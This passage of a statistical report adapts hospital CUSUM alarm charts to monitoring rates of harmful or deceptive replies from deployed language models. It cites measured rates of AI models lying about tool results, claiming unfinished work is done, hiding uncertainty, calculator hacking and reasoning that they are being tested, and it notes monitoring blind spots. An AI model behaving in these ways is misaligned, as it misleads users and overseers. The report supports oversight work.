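|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time mothers | 0.60% | 755th and 1,387th | 0.93%, 0.95% | 0.52% |
| Other mothers | 0.29% | 393rd and 811th | 1.02%, 0.96% | 0.24% |

After the last alarms, both rates were below their baselines. No one had intervened, because the analysis was retrospective. An investigator who took the rates before the alarms at face value would have concluded that the training no longer had a benefit, and would then have credited whatever they did next with restoring it.

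There were 27 cases over the year, ten more than expected. At a known baseline of 0.44%, chance alone would produce 27 or more in about 2% of years. The baseline was estimated from only about 66 cases, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to between 4% and 5%. The evidence for a real rise is therefore moderate. Sibanda and Sibanda stress that a real rise does not necessarily mean that care got worse.

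Their alarm limits were also low. Each case added about 0.4 to a score with a limit of 1, so three cases close together could set off an alarm. At the baseline rates, the charts would average 1,730 deliveries between false alarms for first-time mothers and 3,500 for the others. That implies about 1.7 false alarms in the year, compared with the four alarms observed. They chose these limits because they considered fast detection more important than avoiding false alarms.

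Two papers describe procedures that use data collected after an alarm. In *On sequential detection of a shift in the probability*, Kenett and Pollak (1983) modify Page's CUSUM to use the observations that keep arriving when nobody can stop or repair the process at once. They provide a table for choosing a version with a specified rate of false alarms. In *Analysing post‐alarm data in a monitoring system*, Chen, Connelly and Mantel (1993) address systems that monitor many diseases in many communities, where alarms are frequent even if each chart rarely gives a false one. They use the data after an alarm to confirm or reject it, and expect this to remove about 75% of false alarms but somewhat delay the recognition of true ones.

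In the running example, a simple rule of this kind is to confirm an alarm only if the next 100,000 replies contain at least 13 harmful ones. Under the Poisson distribution, this rule rejects 79% of false alarms and confirms 96% of real doublings in the rate of harmful replies, but only 73% of 50% increases. A quicker rule requires at least seven harmful replies in the next 50,000. It rejects 76% of false alarms and confirms 87% of doublings. If harmful replies are serious, the operator can take a reversible precaution while waiting.

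### The chance that an alarm is real

An in-control ARL does not by itself give the probability that an alarm is real, which also depends on how often real rises occur. Suppose false alarms come every A trials on average and real rises every M trials. If the chart catches every real rise and each is soon corrected, the share of alarms that are real is about

A / (A + M).

The next table applies this at 100,000 replies a day.

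| Real rises occur about | One false alarm per 1 million replies | One per 10 million | One per 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| once a month | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| once a year | 3% | 22% | 35% |
| once in five years | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |

If the adverse event rate really rises once a year, nearly four out of five alarms from the running example's chart would be false. Making false alarms half as frequent raises the share of alarms that are real from 22% to 35% and adds little to the detection delay.

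Later data change these odds. The 13-event rule confirms 96% of alarms caused by a doubling and 21% of false alarms, so confirmation multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by about 4.6. If an alarm has a 22% chance of being real, that chance rises to 56% when the rule confirms it and falls to about 1% when the rule rejects it.

An alarm is also more likely to be real if it comes soon after a model update. Suppose the operator updates the model once a month, and one update a year doubles the rate of harmful replies. About 95% of those doublings would cause an alarm within 260,000 replies. Over a year, the chart would give about 0.95 real alarms and 0.31 false ones within 260,000 replies of an update, so an alarm in that period has a 75% chance of being real. An alarm at any other time has a less than 2% chance of being real.

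An organisation with many charts can estimate the share of false alarms without guessing how often real rises occur. Cecil and colleagues multiplied 135 hospital trusts by 122 patient groups and a false-alarm probability of 0.1% a year, which gives about 49 false alarms in three years. The system generated 255 alerts, so up to 19% may have arisen by chance. The other 81% were not all failures of care, because this calculation does not count coding errors or missing risk factors as chance.

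People easily confuse the ARL with the chance that an alarm is real, and MOSS is an example. NHS England's *Annex 4*, which describes MOSS's methods, sets in-control ARLs of 20 for amber signals and 100 for red ones, and equates these with 95% and 99% confidence that a signal is not due to chance. The expected counts are monthly, so the ARLs appear to be in months. If a unit's death rate really doubled once in 20 years, then by the formula above, about 8% of amber signals and 29% of red signals would be real.

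NHS England also reports that MOSS would have signalled in units that later had serious incidents. That is weak support unless we know how often it would have signalled in other units. With an ARL of 20 months, about 45% of units at exactly the national rate would give an amber signal within a year. The limits may still be sensible, since a needless safety check does far less harm than a missed problem, and NHS England compares the system to a smoke alarm. But staff who have been told to be 95% confident in the signals will probably stop trusting them after a few checks find nothing wrong.

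### The display that surgeons prefer

A CUSUM score is hard to interpret because it has no direct clinical meaning. Many surgeons prefer the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which plots a running total of expected minus observed deaths, or sometimes observed minus expected. The total shows the number of deaths above or below expectation, and a change in its slope shows roughly when results changed.

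The VLAD is less good at raising alarms. Woodall and Steiner compared it with a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with about 1,300 patients between false alarms. They simulated 10,000 CUSUMs in each of four scenarios and took the VLAD results from an earlier simulation by O'Neill and colleagues. The next table gives the share of charts beyond their limits at a particular patient.

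| Scenario | Patient | VLAD | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% mortality, as expected | 200th | 3% | 3% |
| 2% mortality instead of 1% from the start | 50th | 8% | 5% |
| The same | 200th | 21% | 32% |
| 10% mortality, as expected, but patients 94 to 99 all die | 100th | 32% | 100% |
| 10% mortality, as expected, then 12.5% after patient 100 | 200th | 7% | 12% |

When mortality was too high from the start, the VLAD did slightly better early on. It did much worse with the six consecutive deaths, because its limits widen over time and earlier good results offset later deaths. Neither chart was quick to detect the smaller rises within 200 patients. Woodall and Steiner recommend showing surgeons the VLAD while a CUSUM in the background generates the signals. One of the VLAD's originators gives the same advice, and MOSS pairs its CUSUM with a similar display.

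### Resetting the chart and reading repeated alarms

A chart that is not reset after an alarm can stay above its limit long after the cause has gone. In the scenario with six consecutive deaths, 37% of the CUSUMs, none of which were reset, were still above the limit at patient 150, although mortality had returned to normal. Resetting the score to zero makes the next alarm depend only on new data. If the repair may have failed, restarting with a head start is better.

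NHS England's *Annex 3* (2025), a guide to reading the MOSS charts, warns that resetting the score does not mean the problem is over. MOSS resets its CUSUM after a red signal but never resets the companion display, so the earlier excess stays visible. Where there are few patients, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that care has not deteriorated. In the simulations in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, most charts for hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year gave no alarm within the year even when care had deteriorated.

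The baseline should normally stay the same after a reset, as it did in the Apgar study. Recalculating it from the period that caused the alarm would treat the higher rate as normal. A new baseline is justified if the investigation finds a lasting and acceptable change, such as a new group of higher-risk patients.

A second alarm soon after a reset is much stronger evidence than the first. If the rate in the running example is still doubled, the chart has about a 95% chance of signaling again within 260,000 replies, compared with under 3% at the baseline rate. But a second alarm does not show whether the rate rose or the baseline was too low all along.

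English hospitals' experience suggests that repeat alerts often have lasting causes other than poor care. Of the 860 mortality alerts generated between 2007 and 2016, 37% came within 12 months of another for the same hospital and condition. Investigators found deficiencies in care in 52% of the repeated cases, of which there were only 27, compared with 75% of single alerts. In the repeated cases, they more often blamed the mix of patients or found nothing to improve. The system withholds repeat alerts for nine months, which spares hospitals duplicate work but could also hide an unsuccessful attempt to fix the problem.

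Some repeat signals do coincide with serious failures. East Kent Hospitals (2026) reported four stillbirths in January 2026 and "a further Level 1" (amber) signal from MOSS. According to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026), an independent review later found that eight babies stillborn there between June 2025 and March 2026 might have survived with better care. Seven more stillbirths followed that review, and the trust has ordered another review.

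## Designing a chart for a deployed language model

A hospital can take its baseline from national death records. The nearest equivalent for language models comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. To forecast these rates before a model's release, the researchers took real conversations with the current model, removed its last reply, had the new model write another, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. After the release, they made the same count on real traffic.

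The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the final reply in each conversation for each type of misbehaviour. For types that depend on intent, such as hiding uncertainty, it could also read the graded model's private reasoning.

The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies. The author calculated the last column from the diffusion approximation, assuming that the operator grades 50,000 replies a day and accepts one false alarm per chart every 200 days.

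| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Days to detect a doubling of the GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.13 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.16 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.17 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.19 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 0.33 |
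| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 0.54 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 0.81 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.88 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 0.90 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 0.95 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.9 |
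| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 2.1 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 2.2 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

The running example's baseline of 10 per 100,000 falls in the lower half of this range. The rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models. A chart built on the same sample could not detect a problem confined to the excluded traffic.

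They also give no sensitivity or false-positive rate for the graders, saying only that OpenAI had validated them for earlier safety reports. The reported rates do put an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because false positives cannot outnumber all positive labels. For hate on GPT-5.2, the false-positive rate was at most about 18 per 100,000.

### A chart for hateful replies

Hate is a useful category to design for because its rate really did double, from 17.9 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Suppose an operator had wanted to know whether the new model was worse than the old one. The choices could have been:

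- baseline rate p0: 17.9 per 100,000, as measured on GPT-5.2
- elevated rate p1: 35.8 per 100,000, a doubling
- replies graded: 50,000 a day, about as many as the study graded in its two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic
- tolerated false alarms: one every 200 days, or every 10 million graded replies.

The likelihood formula gives k = 3,872 graded replies, and the diffusion approximation gives an alarm limit of about 30,100. Starting from a score of zero, the chart would take 77,000 graded replies on average, or about a day and a half, to detect a doubling of the rate. With a head start of half the limit, it would have detected GPT-5.4's actual rate in about 32,000 graded replies, or 15 hours after release.

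The baseline is the least reliable of these choices. At 17.9 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains only about 36 hateful replies, which gives a relative standard error of 17%. Williams and colleagues also found that weekly rates for the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of this variation. An operator who knows when the prompt changed can check whether the baseline moved too. Without those dates, it is safer to design the chart to detect a rise larger than a doubling.

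Grader errors could matter as much. If half of the events flagged at baseline were false positives, a doubling of the true rate would raise the flagged rate by only 50%, and the same chart would take about five days to signal.

An operator would probably chart all 20 categories. If each chart gave a false alarm every 200 days and the false alarms were unrelated, the operator would get one about every ten days. To get only one every 200 days across the whole set, the operator would have to limit each chart to one every 4,000 days. For hate, this lengthens the average delay from 1.5 days to 2.4, a small increase given that there are twenty times fewer false alarms. The operator should set the interval between false alarms in days or graded replies rather than events, because a chart for invented facts with an interval of 2,000 events would give a false alarm every 15 days at GPT-5.2's rate.

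### The number of replies graded sets the speed

A chart can only include replies that a person or program has graded, so none of these calculations uses the service's total traffic. Suppose the service sends 10 million replies a day and the operator grades a random sample. In the next table, the alarm limit is adjusted to keep the false-alarm interval at 200 days.

| Replies graded per day | Average time to detect a doubling | Hateful replies sent in that time |
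|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9 days | 32,000 |
| 50,000 | 1.5 days | 5,500 |
| 500,000 | 5 hours | 790 |
| 10 million (all) | 22 minutes | 55 |

About half of the replies in the last column would have been sent even if the rate had not risen. If traffic grew to 100 million replies a day and the operator still graded 50,000 of them, the delay would stay at a day and a half, but 55,000 hateful replies would go out before the alarm. Each event in the chart would then represent 2,000 hateful replies that reached users, up from 200.

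Grading takes a lot of compute because the graders are large models. With a separate grader prompt for each of the 20 categories, 50,000 replies a day require a million gradings. As with human review, screening all traffic with a lightweight detector and grading only the replies it flags avoids much of this computation.

Random sampling thins out the bursts from repeat users that break the chart's assumption of independence. If one person gets fifty hateful replies from a model in an evening, a random sample of 1 in every 200 replies has less than a 3% chance of including two or more of them.

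### A chart built on a forecast

An operator could also use the forecast as the new model's baseline, but the forecast can be far too low. In calculator hacking, which OpenAI first saw with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

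They did not run a chart, so this calculation is this report's own. It assumes a CUSUM with p0 = 1.7 and p1 = 3.4 per 100,000, and again 50,000 graded replies a day and a false alarm every 200 days. At the true rate, a case arrives every 2,841 graded replies on average, and each one raises the score by nearly the full k of about 40,800. Starting from zero, the chart would have signalled after about six cases, or 17,500 graded replies, which is a little over eight hours.

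This launch is hypothetical. The 1.7 comes from a forecast the team revised after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone had looked at the production results.

The alarm would also have been ambiguous. If GPT-5.4 had kept GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, the same chart would still have signalled in about 32 hours. An alarm would therefore have shown that the forecast was wrong, but not that the new model was worse than the old one. A chart with GPT-5.2's measured rate as its baseline would have taken about 20 hours to detect the rise to 35.2, and its alarm would have indicated that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2.

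Smaller forecasting errors cause the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A chart designed to detect a doubling starts to climb once the true rate exceeds 1.44 times its baseline. GPT-5.4's measured rate was that far above the forecast in nine of the 20 categories, so those nine charts would have tended to raise an alarm, and to raise another after every reset, even if nothing had changed since launch. If the baselines had been the measured rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, seven charts would have climbed because GPT-5.4's measured rates were higher. One of the seven is extremism, where GPT-5.2's rate is based on about two events.

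Some of the forecasting error cancels if the operator takes only the predicted change from the simulation and applies it to the previous model's measured rate. For hate, the simulated rate rose 76%, from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Applying that rise to GPT-5.2's measured rate gives 31, which is closer to the actual 39.0 than the direct forecast of 25.1. Among the nine categories for which the study lists both simulated rates, this correction reduces the number of baselines that are far too low from four to two. It would not have fixed the calculator-hacking forecast if the simulation reproduced that behaviour poorly for only one of the models.

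Forecasts are therefore more useful as predictions to test than as baselines. An operator can run one chart against the old model's measured rate and another against the forecast, then replace both baselines with the new model's measured rate once there is enough data. At 39.0 hateful replies per 100,000 and 50,000 graded replies a day, 100 hateful replies accumulate in about five days.

### Behaviour too rare to count before release

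OpenAI says its method can estimate rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 conversations contains one event on average. With the same grading and false-alarm interval as before, a chart with this baseline would take three weeks to detect a doubling. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies, the operator would see one graded case every 200 days. A chart adds nothing at that rate, and a single case should prompt an investigation.

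Outsiders cannot measure rates as low as the developer can. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. A behaviour must occur about 3 times in 100,000 replies for a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Their predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but far too rough for a CUSUM baseline.

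Other methods search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst replies, generate variations on those prompts, and repeat with a stricter threshold each time. Multiplying the shares that pass each stage gives an estimate of the probability that a random prompt would pass the final threshold. If a tenth pass at each of three stages, the estimate is 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models produce extremely long output.

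However, they used an artificial distribution of prompts and warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. An operator therefore cannot take p0 from these estimates, but can use them to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts and to see which kinds of prompt cause problems.

A chart can detect a rise in failures much sooner if the operator knows which prompts tend to cause them. Suppose a failure occurs in 0.5 of every 100,000 replies, and tests before release show that 90% of cases come from one recognisable 1% of traffic. Within that 1%, the rate is 45 per 100,000. If the operator grades 50,000 of those replies a day, the chart detects a doubling in about 17 hours instead of three weeks. This requires a service that sends at least 5 million replies a day. The operator also still needs a smaller general sample to catch failures that start elsewhere. Williams and colleagues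 suggest a similar approach for simulations, which is to sample more where failures are likely and correct for the resulting bias.

### What others have proposed or tested

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) contains the proposal closest to a CUSUM on harmful replies. Xie proposes scoring each interaction for safety, accuracy or some other property, learning how the scores behave in normal operation, and raising an alarm when a running statistic crosses a limit. This would monitor rates across many conversations, including those of hallucination and refusal. Xie also stresses that successive interactions depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools feed results back, so it may be right to model each score conditional on past interactions. The article is a position paper and contains no data.

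Much of the experimental work is on monitoring a single conversation or reply. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used a second model to score a reply or conversation as it unfolded, and stopped it when the score fell below a fixed threshold, which they set on labelled examples to limit false alarms. On mathematics problems and on conversations with people trying to provoke harm, this rule was competitive with sequential tests that modelled the scores at every step, and it raised alarms earlier.

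That result does not count against using a CUSUM to monitor rates. One clearly harmful reply is reason enough to stop a conversation, so adding up evidence within it may gain little. Detecting a change in the rate requires evidence from many replies, because one harmful reply among 100,000 is almost no evidence of a change. The quality of the second model mattered more than the choice of test. A detector trained for the task caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80% in the other.

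CUSUMs have had mixed results within individual replies and conversations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies one to a single reply to find where the model starts inventing things. In the cases it caught, the CUSUM with learned scores reacted after 11 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 41 for a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed features. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried a CUSUM and four other detectors on quality measures in long dialogues, and none gave a dependable early warning. The model's replies stayed coherent and became more alike as its accuracy fell. The quality measures therefore did not fall with accuracy, and a chart of such measures can miss the failure.

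Other methods compare behaviour across many prompts. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and scores both sets of replies. The test works like a gambler who bets that the scores differ. If the versions behave alike, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so reaching that point is evidence of a change. After the researchers removed the safety training from three models, the test often detected the change with hundreds of prompts. It caught almost 80% of the slightest changes to one model within 2,000 prompts.

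Those numbers apply to toxicity, which the team scored on a continuous scale for every reply, with averages around 0.1. At 10 harmful replies per 100,000, 2,000 prompts would produce 0.2 harmful replies on average, so a yes/no version of the test would have almost no harmful replies to compare. The method also compares two fixed versions, so it suits checking an update but not finding a change that begins months later.

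Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor the average error rate during deployment. They label most outputs with a model, use a few human labels to correct its bias, and raise an alarm when they are confident that the average since launch exceeds a tolerated level. The guarantee against false alarms does not depend on the labelling model being accurate. An average since launch has the same weakness as the MaxSPRT. If the operator tolerates a 50% increase and the rate doubles after 100 normal days, the average stays below the tolerated level for another 100 days, no matter how many replies the operator grades.

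Some of this work addresses graders that change. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeatedly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled examples with the current grader and runs a separate test on the gap between its scores and the human ones. Only a change in the grader can move that gap. This is a formal version of running the detector every day on stored replies. An operator could use it alongside a CUSUM chart without altering the chart.

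As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a CUSUM on the rate of harmful replies from a deployed language model. The closest published use is in radiology. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CUSUMs, risk-adjusted for patients' age and sex, on the findings that commercial AI systems report from chest X-rays. These charts show whether a system has begun to report a finding more or less often, which does not necessarily mean that it makes more errors.

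Small services can avoid sampling. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes a service that screened all 2,035 of its conversations automatically. Clinicians assessed 45 of them in detail and found critical failures in five. That is about 250 per 100,000 conversations, which is high compared with the rates in the table above. But a chart with 1,000 events between false alarms would still need about 4,700 further conversations to detect a doubling of this rate, more than twice as many as the service had handled.
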